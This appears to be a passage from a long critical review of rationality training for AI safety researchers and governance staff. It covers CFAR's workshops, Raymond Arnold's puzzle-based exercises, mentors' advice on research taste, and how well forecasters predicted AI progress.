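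Keys was probably right about the pattern test. He also acknowledged that the personality scales were a sanity check on whether the workshop was doing something, and that they had given CFAR little help in improving its classes. Counting career changes is a more seriously flawed measure because it depends on three judgement calls by staff who wanted the workshops to succeed. It also can't distinguish people who learned to reason better from those who came home persuaded that AI safety was important.

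### Why some techniques survived

Salamon came to think that this confusion between teaching and persuading had affected CFAR's classes as well as its statistics. In *Comment reply* (2022), which she labelled "personal guesswork", she tried to explain why CFAR had made less progress than she had hoped towards an art of rationality that helps with hard problems such as AI risk.

She wrote that CFAR had kept or dropped classes according to whether staff found them convincing, whether students liked them and seemed changed by them, and whether staff liked the changes. She wrote that staff had paid too little attention to whether a class helped anyone make lasting progress on a problem outside the workshop. Students did like the workshops. CFAR once asked 20 randomly chosen alumni how glad they were to have come, and the 18 who replied gave an average of 9.6 out of 10.

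Her explanation holds even if nobody was careless. Suppose one instructor checks whether a technique helps people with their research, while another polishes an exercise that participants respond well to. The first waits months for an unclear and possibly disappointing answer, while the second has a better class by Sunday. Other staff notice the better class, and soon the first instructor is also spending more time on exercises that participants like.

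Salamon had once hoped that participants' own goals would be a check on whether the techniques worked. But many people wanted to do well in graduate school, speak better in public or get on with their partners. For goals like these, the quickest signs of progress often come from influencing other people, or oneself. She contrasts these goals with mathematics, programming, woodwork and alignment research that really improves someone's understanding, where success depends more on predicting or building things. If she is right, technical research is a much better place to develop and test these techniques than community building, where persuading people is a large part of the job.

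Salamon had also hoped that caring about AI safety would supply the discipline, but it didn't, or not enough, because nobody could tell within a useful time whether a technique was making AI safer. But CFAR could see very quickly whether people took up careers in AI safety, thought the staff impressive, or seemed likely to defer to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on AI alignment. Between 2018 and 2020, CFAR ran workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, partly to recruit for MIRI. MIRI kept some of its research private, so Salamon wanted participants to judge its quality from the thinking they saw at the workshop. However, she avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks and often withheld opinions that might look stupid or go against MIRI's views.

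Salamon describes some exceptions. Programmes that supported MIRI's researchers were sometimes fruitful, and a few techniques gained standing because they had contributed to specific research progress. One was Focusing, a method from the psychologist Eugene Gendlin in which a person attends to a vague sense that something is off until she can say what it is. In the comments on a later post, *What’s going on at CFAR?* (2025), Salamon gives the example of Edward Kmett, who tried a class on Focusing for research and made a small breakthrough on something that had long had him stuck. This is the right kind of evidence, though a single case can't show how often the class works.

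### Internal double crux

Salamon's main example in *Comment reply* is internal double crux, a technique she developed in which one person takes both sides of a disagreement. She led many people through a 90-minute version about AI risk. They asked themselves whether the risk was real and whether words such as "AI" referred to anything sensible. The aim was to combine their abstract beliefs with what they actually expected to happen, until they reached a view that every part of them could accept.

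The idea for the technique came from mathematics. Someone reading a textbook may check a proof, find it sound, and still not see why the theorem has to be true. They then argue back and forth with themselves until it becomes obvious. Salamon modelled the technique on this and believed she was helping people think, not pushing them towards a conclusion. But she featured it prominently in the workshops on AI risk largely because it often persuaded people to take the risk seriously.

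Salamon later used the technique with a man she calls Bob, who had burnt out badly while working directly on AI safety. After the session he happily reported that he was no longer very worried about burning out again. He returned to the work and burnt out again about a year later. Salamon has several similar stories involving other people and inner disagreements. She guesses that the technique often let the part of the mind that is good with words overpower the part that isn't, even when the wordless part was right. People could use it to talk themselves into whatever they already had some motive to believe.

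Bob might have burnt out again even without the session, and nobody counted the people the technique helped. But his case shows how badly CFAR's measures could have misled it. Right after the session, he was satisfied and free of an inner conflict. A few months later he was back at work on AI safety, and a survey at that point could well have recorded an increase in his expected impact. A method that makes people confident about AI risk may also fail to make them more accurate, and calibration training exists to teach people to tell confidence from accuracy.

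### Replies to Salamon

Several people who replied to Salamon thought CFAR had done better than she suggested. One defended internal double crux, and remembered instructors telling people to be open to either outcome, to let the wordless side express itself in its own way, and not to insult it with a silly name. This commenter came away listening to that side much more, and spent most of each session doing so. The same instructions may work for people who want to find something out but not for those who want to be persuaded.

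Another commenter credited CFAR with a balanced workshop and argued against correcting one bias at a time. People tend to underestimate how long their projects will take and to care too little about distant rewards. Someone with both faults may start about the right number of projects, because the optimism makes up for the impatience. If a calibration class corrects only the optimism, she may stop starting projects. Trials of debiasing training count any reduction in a bias as an improvement, so they would record this as a success.

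A former CFAR employee thought Salamon had understated how hard the task was, since few people may have had the right starting qualities and the training might take ten years to show results. The one-year studies would then have been far too early to measure its effects, but CFAR would also have had little chance of learning which classes worked. The earliest participants passed the ten-year mark in 2022, though CFAR does not seem to have published a follow-up of them.

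Someone who had never attended a workshop wrote that several techniques from CFAR's free handbook had worked very well when a suitable situation came up and they remembered to use them. Gick and Holyoak's students also often didn't think to use the fortress story when it was relevant.

CFAR itself may have had that difficulty. When a commenter asked whether it had ever done a premortem on its own plans, Salamon said she wished it had. Staff had discussed what would happen if the money ran out or a particular workshop flopped, but she did not recall doing much of this for the long-term goals. CFAR taught a technique very much like the premortem, but its staff don't seem to have used it on those goals, where it might have helped most.

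### The revived workshops

CFAR resumed its workshops in November 2025 with a pilot in California, and scheduled another near Austin, Texas, for January 2026. The format is much the same as before, with about 25 participants spending four and a half days in a house. According to *What's going on at CFAR?*, about two thirds of the material, including trigger-action plans, comes from the old workshops. The rest is new and mostly about using techniques without forcing oneself into somebody else's plan. The instructors now work part-time, partly so that nobody's livelihood depends on CFAR continuing. *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* gives the price as $2,000 to $5,000, depending on income.

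CFAR's aims have changed more than its classes. Salamon writes that CFAR no longer plans its work around recruiting people to AI safety or persuading them to support better AI policy. Most of its donations used to come from people concerned about AI risk, many of whom gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI. She also thinks that she and some colleagues used to pay most attention to participants who looked useful for AI safety, and that they tried to do something "to" their guests. If CFAR can't support itself under the new approach, she plans to close it rather than return to the old one.

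Feedback from participants so far comes from exit surveys and the staff's own impressions. The favourite activity in November was Questing, a session of three and a half hours in which people took turns of about ten minutes as the "hero", who works on anything they like, and the "sidekick", who helps as the hero directs. Similar exercises at earlier workshops had left many people feeling hurried or attacked, but Salamon found this one friendly and spacious. Staff also heard more remarks than usual about how friendly everyone was. These are good signs for a workshop that wants to stop pushing people around, but they mainly show what people liked, a weakness Salamon identified in 2022, rather than whether the techniques work.

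Duncan Sabien, CFAR's former curriculum director, who wrote its handbook, distrusts the change. In a reply to *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, he said he would strongly discourage his friends and family from attending. He thought that more than 95% of past participants had no problem, but that some staff had put their own agendas ahead of the interests of the remaining participants. His warning is hard to assess because he chose not to give details and had not dealt with CFAR since 2019, but part of it matches what Salamon says about her own past conduct.

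Salamon seems aware that the workshops need better evidence. She asked readers what data CFAR should collect to see how participants are doing and how CFAR is affecting them, and how to build in tasks that test people's new habits of thought against the physical world. Her model was the Burning Man festival, where people experiment with their identities but also have to repair complicated electronics in a desert without spare parts. CFAR participants can ask for their money back if, two weeks after going home, they don't think the workshop was worth it. Refund requests are a stricter measure than a rating form, but CFAR has not said how many participants make them.

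Most of what CFAR teaches has not been tested in a randomised trial, and Salamon says that maximum reliance on data is not one of its principles. CFAR's small scale also makes trials difficult. It counts about 1,900 attendances at its longer programmes, including repeat visits, and for 2026 it planned about four main workshops with roughly 100 places in total. Even if CFAR filled every place and had another 100 willing applicants as controls, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is larger than nearly every change in the 2015 study.

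## Reports from technical alignment research

Salamon thought CFAR had kept the classes that participants liked rather than the ones that helped them solve problems. Raymond Arnold's training, which he began in 2023, starts with hard puzzles that have a right answer, so people find out within an hour or two whether their thinking worked. They then use the same methods on their own plans.

*Feedbackloop-first Rationality* divides the programme into five parts. People practise on puzzles from several fields, at the edge of their ability. After each puzzle, they work out how they could have thought better. They look for new puzzles that are closer to their real goals, and for ways to get more feedback in their actual jobs. Fifth, they try some things that seem helpful even if nobody can explain why, though Arnold thought earlier rationality training had relied on this too much.

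### One puzzle, from first guess to review

The puzzles in *Thinking Physics* are multiple-choice, and most of them need little mathematics. In "The Expansion of Nothing", one of the puzzles Arnold recommends in *Solve Thinking Physics*, someone heats an iron disc with a hole in the middle, and the reader has to decide whether the hole gets wider, gets narrower or stays the same.

Suppose a researcher tries it (the numbers here are invented). She spends the first 20 minutes alone. Metal expands when heated, so she pictures it spreading into the hole and writes down 70% for narrower, 20% for wider and 10% for no change. Arnold tells people to aim for 95% confidence, as a rough sign that no real confusion remains, so she doesn't look up the answer yet.

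She spends the next 20 minutes with a partner, who suggests imagining a solid disc with a circle drawn on it. Heat enlarges the whole disc in proportion, so the circle grows too. Cutting along the circle before heating shouldn't change that. She now gives 96% to "wider", checks the book and finds she is right.

The last 20 minutes are for review. She notices that she had pictured the metal's inner edge moving without considering what happened to the rest of the ring, and that picturing something solid in place of the hole helped. Arnold would also have her ask how this relates to her job.

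Any transfer depends on the review, where feedback is weaker. She can check in the book that the hole gets wider, but not whether "replace an absence with an object" is a lesson worth remembering. Still, Arnold grades himself mainly on whether he learned something new about how to think, and only partly on whether he got the answer right.

### Forty hours of practice

Arnold spent about 40 hours on these puzzles over two weeks, according to *Rationality Research Report*, and was exhausted every evening. By the end, he felt he had become significantly better at them. He aimed to get all five questions right on a final test and got one wrong.

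Five questions are too few to show much. Someone who gets 60% of such questions right in the long run would score at least four out of five about a third of the time. Arnold also gives no starting score, so the evidence that he improved is mainly his own impression. If he did improve, he may have learned some physics or got used to one author's tricks. The hardest version of his challenge even allows people to use their guesses about the author's psychology.

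He had already seen on his first problem that work can feel very productive and still lead to the wrong answer. He had listed several approaches, tried each one, looked for considerations he had missed, and made models and estimates. His study partner relied more on thought experiments and got the right answer.

In *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* (2024), Arnold says he eventually found a better sign. He once reached a model of a problem so clear that any other answer would have surprised him, and after that he could tell when parts of a model were still vague. He still made mistakes, mostly through impatience. This is hard to reconcile with Kahneman and Klein's conclusion that people have no internal sign of a correct intuition. Perhaps Arnold learned such a sign for physics puzzles, where he could check the feeling against an answer every time. Someone working on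 an unsolved alignment problem can't check whether the same feeling is reliable there.

In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, Arnold proposed a good test of the training. A large group would spend a few months working on hard problems from several very different fields in random order. If the training works, people who meet a problem late in the programme should do better on it than people who meet it early. The random order would rule out differences in ability or problem difficulty as explanations, and a separate control group would skip the programme.

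He does not seem to have run this trial. He later wrote that it was still the right goal, but that it would take a lot of smart people's time and would show only what works on average, not whether the training is worthwhile for a particular person. That is true, but a funder or research programme would need to know the average effect.

### Junior researchers and a puzzle game

In early 2024, Arnold tried his exercises on scholars from MATS, a programme that matches junior alignment researchers with experienced mentors. He ran a one-day workshop based on *Thinking Physics*, then held one-to-one sessions with three scholars using *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. People normally solve it by experimenting, but Arnold had the scholars write a complete plan before making a move, with a probability for each step.

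He later described how three junior alignment researchers, apparently the same ones, had got on. Each of them decided that the level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and then gave that assumption about a 70% chance. When the plan failed, they picked another doubtful assumption and gave it 70% as well. Each made three attempts, and all nine predictions were wrong. Only one person ever went lower, to 60%. If these probabilities had been accurate, the chance of nine failures would have been

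0.3⁸ × 0.4 ≈ 0.00003

or roughly 1 in 40,000.

These researchers were badly overconfident, at least in this game. Arnold probably told the story because the result was striking, but another group of young people made similar mistakes in a session he didn't run. A later group that included more experienced AI safety people did better. One of them solved the level on the first try, and another failed but had predicted a suitably low chance of success. Experience may explain the difference, but so may ability or skill at puzzles. None of this shows that training corrects overconfidence, and Arnold doesn't report whether the MATS scholars went on to do better research.

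He became good at a calibration quiz within a couple of hours, but the skill did not carry over well to predictions about things he cared about. In *“Fractal Strategy” workshop report* (2024), he writes that he had been interested in calibration for real life since 2020 but had become good enough for it to matter only three weeks earlier. This is one person's memory, but it is more credible than a favourable report would be, because he would have liked the skill to transfer.

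He found that the easiest things to predict are seldom useful to know. He now teaches people to ask what they would observe if their plan failed, or if another plan turned out to be much better. He thinks most of the immediate benefit comes from asking the question, before anyone puts a number on it.

A colleague doubted that teaching MATS scholars was a good idea. The colleague thought that the programme had not selected scholars strictly enough for teaching all of them to be promising, and that no amount of teaching could give people the deep habits of thought that alignment needs if they lacked them. Arnold disagreed, but the objection led him to consider other ways to help, such as weekly coaching, or assistants who notice when a researcher has lost track of the goal. He knew of one senior researcher who felt two to four times as productive after getting an assistant. This account is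 second-hand, and an assistant also saves time in ordinary ways. But in the forecasting tournament, too, working with other people helped more than a lesson did.

### The strategy workshops

Arnold ran a four-day workshop on planning in April 2024. Nine people came, and two dropped out. They practised on puzzles and games on the first day, wrote at least two big-picture plans on the second, and spent part of the third working on their second-favourite plan so that it would feel like a real option.

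He had hoped that people would leave with much better plans, but *"Fractal Strategy" workshop report* says that nobody made a major change to a long-term plan. Two people said they basically no longer had a plan, having spent much of the time on how they make plans. Another realised that they really needed a holiday. Eight people rated the workshop against what they would otherwise have been doing, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant "about the same". The average was 5.5, and nobody gave it less than 4. On average, they would have paid about $800 for the workshop.

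These are decent ratings for a first attempt, but they measure satisfaction, as CFAR's exit surveys did. Arnold used the methods for about three weeks before his own plans changed much, so four days may have been too short. Even if everyone had changed their plans, this would not have shown that the new plans were better.

The most relevant favourable report, *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop*, comes from a shorter workshop in October 2024. Its writer was a research lead at Timaeus, an alignment research organisation. They tried three levels over two sessions of the *Baba Is You* exercise, and later realised that they had run into trouble on all three because they felt sure the game worked a certain way and so ruled out possibilities too early. Keeping a running log of their thoughts helped them see this.

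After returning to work, the writer guessed that the workshop's methods and other deliberate practice had already saved time "measured in days", and that fully learning these lessons at the start of the year might have saved months. They valued the workshop at between $1,000 and $10,000. This is a firsthand report of transfer to alignment research, but the estimate of days saved is partly a forecast about the coming months, and the writer kept the four concrete examples private.

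Other factors could also explain the benefit. The writer was already keen on deliberate practice and had done both of the main exercises before. They also spent much of the weekend writing about their real plans, and that could save a research lead several days even without any training in how to think. A useful comparison group would get the same free weekend and a quiet room, but no lessons.

Arnold also chose his participants carefully. *The Cognitive Bootcamp Agreement* asks for people who have decision-making power on a large project, don't mainly struggle with getting things done, and don't suspect they are close to burnout. These criteria sensibly select people who can use the training, but such people would probably do well without it. Participants who gained little also have less reason to write about it publicly.

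### The skills that lasted

After a year of practice, Arnold listed the skills that had proved most general, both in exercises and in his job:

- taking breaks and naps
- using paper, spreadsheets and bigger screens to hold what doesn't fit in one's head
- being patient with confusion
- knowing what real understanding feels like
- working backwards from the goal
- asking what the goal is
- keeping several plans or hypotheses in play, ideally three

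He learned to work backwards by playing *Baba Is You*, where he kept fiddling with whatever was within reach and later found it had nothing to do with solving the level. He also thinks that people with only two hypotheses tend to treat all evidence as support for one or the other, and that having three makes it more natural to think of a fourth.

This list is more informative than an exit survey because it records what someone still used after a year. Arnold also had a small piece of evidence that the habits had lasted. He had once estimated a 10% chance that, in a given week six months later, he would tell a colleague to make several plans and pick the best. That week, he did so more than once.

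But Arnold judged the results himself, and his job was mainly designing forum software, not doing alignment research. Some of the list is also common sense. A researcher who works better after a nap has benefited from the advice but hasn't learned a new way to reason. After about six months of work spread over a year and a half, Arnold concluded that the progress was promising enough to continue but not overwhelming evidence for a sceptic.

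### Whether puzzles resemble research

One sceptic asked Arnold how he knew that anything transferred. Deliberate practice works best when it closely resembles the real task, and planning a route through *Baba Is You* may have little in common with planning a research project. The sceptic said it would be convincing if the methods helped people make progress on big problems they had already been stuck on for a while.

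Arnold replied that the puzzles take up only the first day. People work on the large, open-ended problems in their lives on the second day, and on their everyday work on the third. He also listed the kinds of feedback they get.

| Activity | Resemblance to real work | How people tell whether it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles and games | Slight | The right answer, within about two hours |
| Big-picture plans | Close | Their own sense of whether the new plan beats the old one |
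| One-hour blocks of ordinary work | Very close | Their own reflection after each hour |
| Use of the skills six months later | Very close | Whether they still use them and find them useful |

This answers part of the objection, because people do practise applying the methods to real problems. But the more realistic the work is, the more people have to rely on their own opinion of how it went, and Arnold's first *Thinking Physics* problem shows how wrong that opinion can be. He said he basically never felt stuck on impossible-looking problems any more, but acknowledged that this wasn't much evidence, because people easily deceive themselves about whether their approach is good.

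Games also pose a problem because somebody designed them. A commenter pointed out that a newcomer to a strategy game can do well by guessing what the designer would have thought fair or fun. Nobody designed physics or AI systems to be solvable in that way. Arnold agreed that many of the skills were specific to games, but he had people play each game only once and mix it with other tasks. He mainly wanted them to get into the habit of making rough estimates that helped them choose.

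A longer exchange under *Rationality Research Report* was about whether general methods can help much. One commenter accepted that people in many fields break skills into subskills, but guessed that about 95% of any useful procedure for doing so would be specific to the field. Without that knowledge, the commenter argued, the general method leaves too many options. The commenter attributed scientific discoveries more to luck and to many people searching in different places than to individuals with good general principles, and thought such principles could save a group from basic errors but not improve its best work.

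Arnold agreed that science usually works this way, but he doubted that this would solve the problems he cares about in time. He said that whether he could raise the ceiling was a serious question for him. The time pressure is a good reason to want a general method, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

Another critic, replying to *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, thought that putting feedback first could harm alignment research. Feedback works well in engineering, where people know what they are trying to build and can check how close they are. In a young science, researchers often don't know what they are aiming at, and much of the work is finding new possibilities. Someone who insists on quick feedback may end up working on whatever provides it. Arnold shares some of this worry, since he thinks it unclear whether researchers can learn much about far more capable AI systems from quick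 results with today's.

### Two people who took the long route

A commenter who strongly favours this kind of training thought Arnold had understated the effort it takes. The commenter estimated a year or two of full-time work spread over three to five years, about as much as a degree, and thought occasional short reviews would achieve little of the benefit. The commenter could name only two people who had become reasonably impressive through deliberate practice and training: Nate Soares, who went on to lead MIRI, and the alignment researcher Alex Turner.

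Both men learned a lot of difficult technical material, so their success may owe more to subject knowledge than to general reasoning. They may also have had unusual ability from the start, and several years of hard work would improve almost anyone. Nobody has counted the people who put in similar effort and didn't succeed. But if the commenter is right about the time needed, a weekend workshop could at best get people started, and a follow-up after six months would miss most of the effect.

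### Research taste

Chris Olah, a leading researcher on the inner workings of neural networks, distinguishes research taste from technique in the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*. Taste is judgement about which problems and approaches to pursue, while technique in machine learning includes training models and writing good code. He thinks taste is probably the hardest skill to develop.

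Neel Nanda, who works in the same area and mentors for MATS, defines taste more broadly in *My Research Process* (2025). He includes every open-ended decision in a project, such as whether to spend another week on a strange result or which experiment would distinguish between two explanations. He divides taste into intuition, knowledge of the field, a sense of the big picture, and enough conviction to get through setbacks. Conviction can mislead, because people usually become confident in their ideas well before their intuitions are good.

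Because it can take months or years to learn whether a project was worth doing, Nanda recommends several ways to learn more from each decision:

- Predict what a mentor will advise before asking, and find out why when the prediction is wrong.
- Repeat the mentor's reasoning in one's own words and ask what is missing.
- Guess a paper's methods and results before reading them.
- Keep a research log, and review whether success came from luck, execution or judgement.

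Predicting a mentor's answer is a clever exercise because it gives students feedback in minutes instead of months. But it only teaches them to match the mentor, which is fine if the mentor has good taste. That is hard to judge in alignment because, as Arnold points out, the most respected researchers still disagree deeply about what the hard parts are and what counts as progress. A student could learn to predict her mentor very well and still be working on the wrong problem.

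Arnold wanted to find out whether taste could be general. He imagined asking experts in several fields where people agree on what expertise looks like to write questions about what to do in a given situation and what would happen next. Trainees would answer by general reasoning, compare their answers with the experts', and gradually learn which of their intuitions hold up across fields. They could then use those intuitions to choose between approaches to alignment. He admitted that this would take a very long time and might well not work.

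Nanda's experience suggests that research taste is mostly specific to a field. He writes that it "often translates poorly from other fields" and can bring counterproductive habits. He does call good judgement a fairly general skill, but he means that it carries over between decisions within a research project, partly, he says, because they draw on the same knowledge. In his own field, a researcher has to understand how the standard neural networks work, what earlier studies found and what each common technique can reveal. Without this knowledge, she can't tell a surprising result from a routine one, however carefully she reasons.

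He also thinks mentors are perhaps the biggest help in developing taste. *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025) likewise recommends trying things, making predictions, seeing which were right, and using a mentor to speed this up. He thinks talent matters too, but that people learn most of their taste. Many of the people he mentors begin by clinging to flawed ideas, and watching a few of those ideas fail tends to help them.

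This is useful testimony from someone who has trained many researchers, but it doesn't establish what predicts success. Mentors choose applicants who already look promising, so a good mentor's students would probably do better than most even if they learned little from the mentor. A mentor is also likely to notice the cases where mentoring helped. To separate these causes, a programme like MATS could score applicants on subject knowledge and general reasoning before they start, then have outside researchers judge the later work of all applicants, including those it rejected.

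Nanda's advice includes much of what rationality trainers teach, such as making explicit predictions and checking them afterwards. But his students practise on their own experiments, so the skill needs to transfer much less. A policy analyst could copy the routine, but if Nanda is right about research taste, she would have to build her judgement from policy cases.

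## Reports from AI governance and community building

Governance staff rarely find out whether a law made anyone safer, but many of their decisions depend on how fast AI will improve. Forecasts of AI progress have dates, so anyone can check them later. Checking them shows how much good general reasoning helps someone in a subject they don't specialise in.

### Superforecasters and specialists on AI

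In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were superforecasters, and the others were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that have since resolved.

The table shows four AI results and the probability each group had given them beforehand. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a set of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students.

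| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached Olympiad gold standard in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four results. These errors are related, because all four results depended on how quickly AI systems learned to reason. Anyone who underestimated that would probably get all four wrong.

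Optimism about technology, as well as knowledge of AI, may explain why the specialists did better on AI. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but on climate technology their predictions were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million.

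Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters could not beat simple rules that extended the current trend or predicted no change. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which such rules predict well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

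The most awkward result for governance is that people's accuracy on short-term forecasting questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of extinction. If one adviser tells a minister that the risk is 20% and another says 0.1%, the minister can't yet decide whom to believe by asking which of them has been better at short-term forecasts.

### When the usual rule misleads

Starting from a comparison class was associated with the most accurate forecasts in the geopolitical tournament, but a later question about mathematics shows how this approach can fail.

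*Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts and superforecasters about AI. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven famous mathematical problems, one of which had already been solved. Experts gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2030, and superforecasters gave similar estimates.

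OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis two months later. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a remark by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

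Many panellists who gave low probabilities reasoned from a comparison class, the record of one problem solved in 25 years. Most of those who gave high probabilities ignored that record or argued that AI had made it irrelevant. They pointed to AI's results at the Olympiad and to a statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company was close to solving one of the problems. A good teacher of forecasting would tell people to ask whether anything has changed since the record began. But answering that requires a fair amount of knowledge about AI and mathematics, and even the experts on the panel disagreed widely.

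Some of the low forecasts were based on the prize rules. At least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and an award, so several panellists thought an award by 2027 almost impossible whatever AI could do. Their careful reading of the rules may yet earn them a good score, but an official who took their numbers as a forecast of what AI could do by 2027 would have been badly misled.

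### Timelines two decades apart

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports another survey of the panel, conducted in April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

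One of the panel's short-term forecasts looked too cautious before the survey had closed. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, measures how long a software task AI can complete with 80% success, based on the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

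Since the first survey in 2025, the superforecasters' average on a ten-level scale of AI's expected impact by 2040 had risen by 0.39, compared with 0.20 for the experts. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. The larger rise is modest evidence that superforecasters update quickly, which is one of the skills Arnold hopes will work in any field. But they had started with lower expectations than the experts, so they had further to move.

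The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

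Differences in definition don't explain a gap of about two decades, since outperforming top experts is harder than outperforming 90% of professionals. The institute's survey was six months older, and its panel may have changed its estimates since. But both groups think in probabilities, write down their reasons and revise their numbers, so people can use very similar methods and still give a government opposite advice about how much time it has. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all had shortened their estimates and none seemed especially reliable.

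The AI Futures Project does many of the things that rationality trainers recommend. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked the project's scenario against events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure the researchers later raised to 75%. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly and felt somewhat more confident (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

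Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues had to make a much larger change. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI's help alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

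A single surprise from an event given a 4% chance doesn't show that someone is badly calibrated, because such events should happen about one time in 25. These researchers knew the subject, had an explicit model and graded themselves in public, but the outcome still surprised them. In August they didn't have METR's measurement of progress inside a private company. A government that wants better forecasts might therefore gain more from a legal right to such measurements than from training its analysts.

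### From a forecast to a policy

Policy staff also need to predict how AI will affect business and public opinion. People who follow AI closely seem to find these effects harder to predict than test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some professional or academic experience of AI. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI becomes better than humans at every task. The first five rows below are tests of AI in mathematics, machine-learning research, programming, computer use and cybersecurity.

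| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

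The forecasters were close on most of the tests, but underestimated revenue by almost half and expected about three times as much public concern as there was. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from medium to high for the risk that its models help people make biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI did. Some of their written reasons suggest that they overrated OpenAI's reluctance to report bad news and underrated how much a model could help a beginner.

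Ajeya Cotra, who came third, made the same kind of mistake on revenue. She scored her forecasts in Planned Obsolescence and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about the tests and much too pessimistic about revenue. Epoch AI suggests that better data on real-world effects would help, since forecasters had less to extrapolate from than they did with tests. That is probably right, but it supports collecting facts about the subject rather than more practice in general reasoning.

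Even a perfect forecast would leave most policy work undone. Suppose an official knew that AI would be able to do a top researcher's job in October 2027. She would still have to decide which companies a law should cover and what powers its inspectors need, and then win the votes to pass it. She might also have to persuade a rival country to accept similar limits. These tasks require knowledge of law, institutions and the people she negotiates with. Comparing several plans might help her with each task, but only if she knows enough to think of good ones, as Willingham would point out.

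The November forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but many people in governance want to bring one about. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If their estimate is right, it is a good reason to hurry, but it doesn't help a negotiator work out what China would accept or how to check that both sides were keeping their word.

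In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster's reasoning about self-driving cars comes closer to policy work. He thinks of AI's abilities as a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because companies have to deal with new regulations in one city after another. The analogy could apply to many technologies, but it gives him a useful estimate only because he knows something about how those regulations work.

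### What governance staff say helped them

Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) includes several people's accounts of how they came to work on AI governance. Bergal works at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), on a team that tries to increase the number of talented people working to prevent global catastrophes.

Catherine Brewer, who makes governance grants at Coefficient Giving, called a summer fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, "super helpful". It gave her a better network and time to find out what people in the field were doing. She said it may also have improved her thinking somewhat. Her colleague Julian Hazell credited the same fellowship and a career grant with making him useful much sooner, though he thought he would probably have entered the field anyway.

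Neither Brewer nor Hazell mentions calibration, double crux or any other named technique. This is only weak evidence that they don't use such techniques, because Bergal asked Brewer how she came to her work and Hazell what he thought of efforts to bring people into the field, but didn't ask either of them how they reason. It would be better to ask policy staff to explain how they reached each judgement in a recent memo. If they were asked about "rationality skills" in general, they might mostly remember the training they liked.

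### How people came to AI safety work

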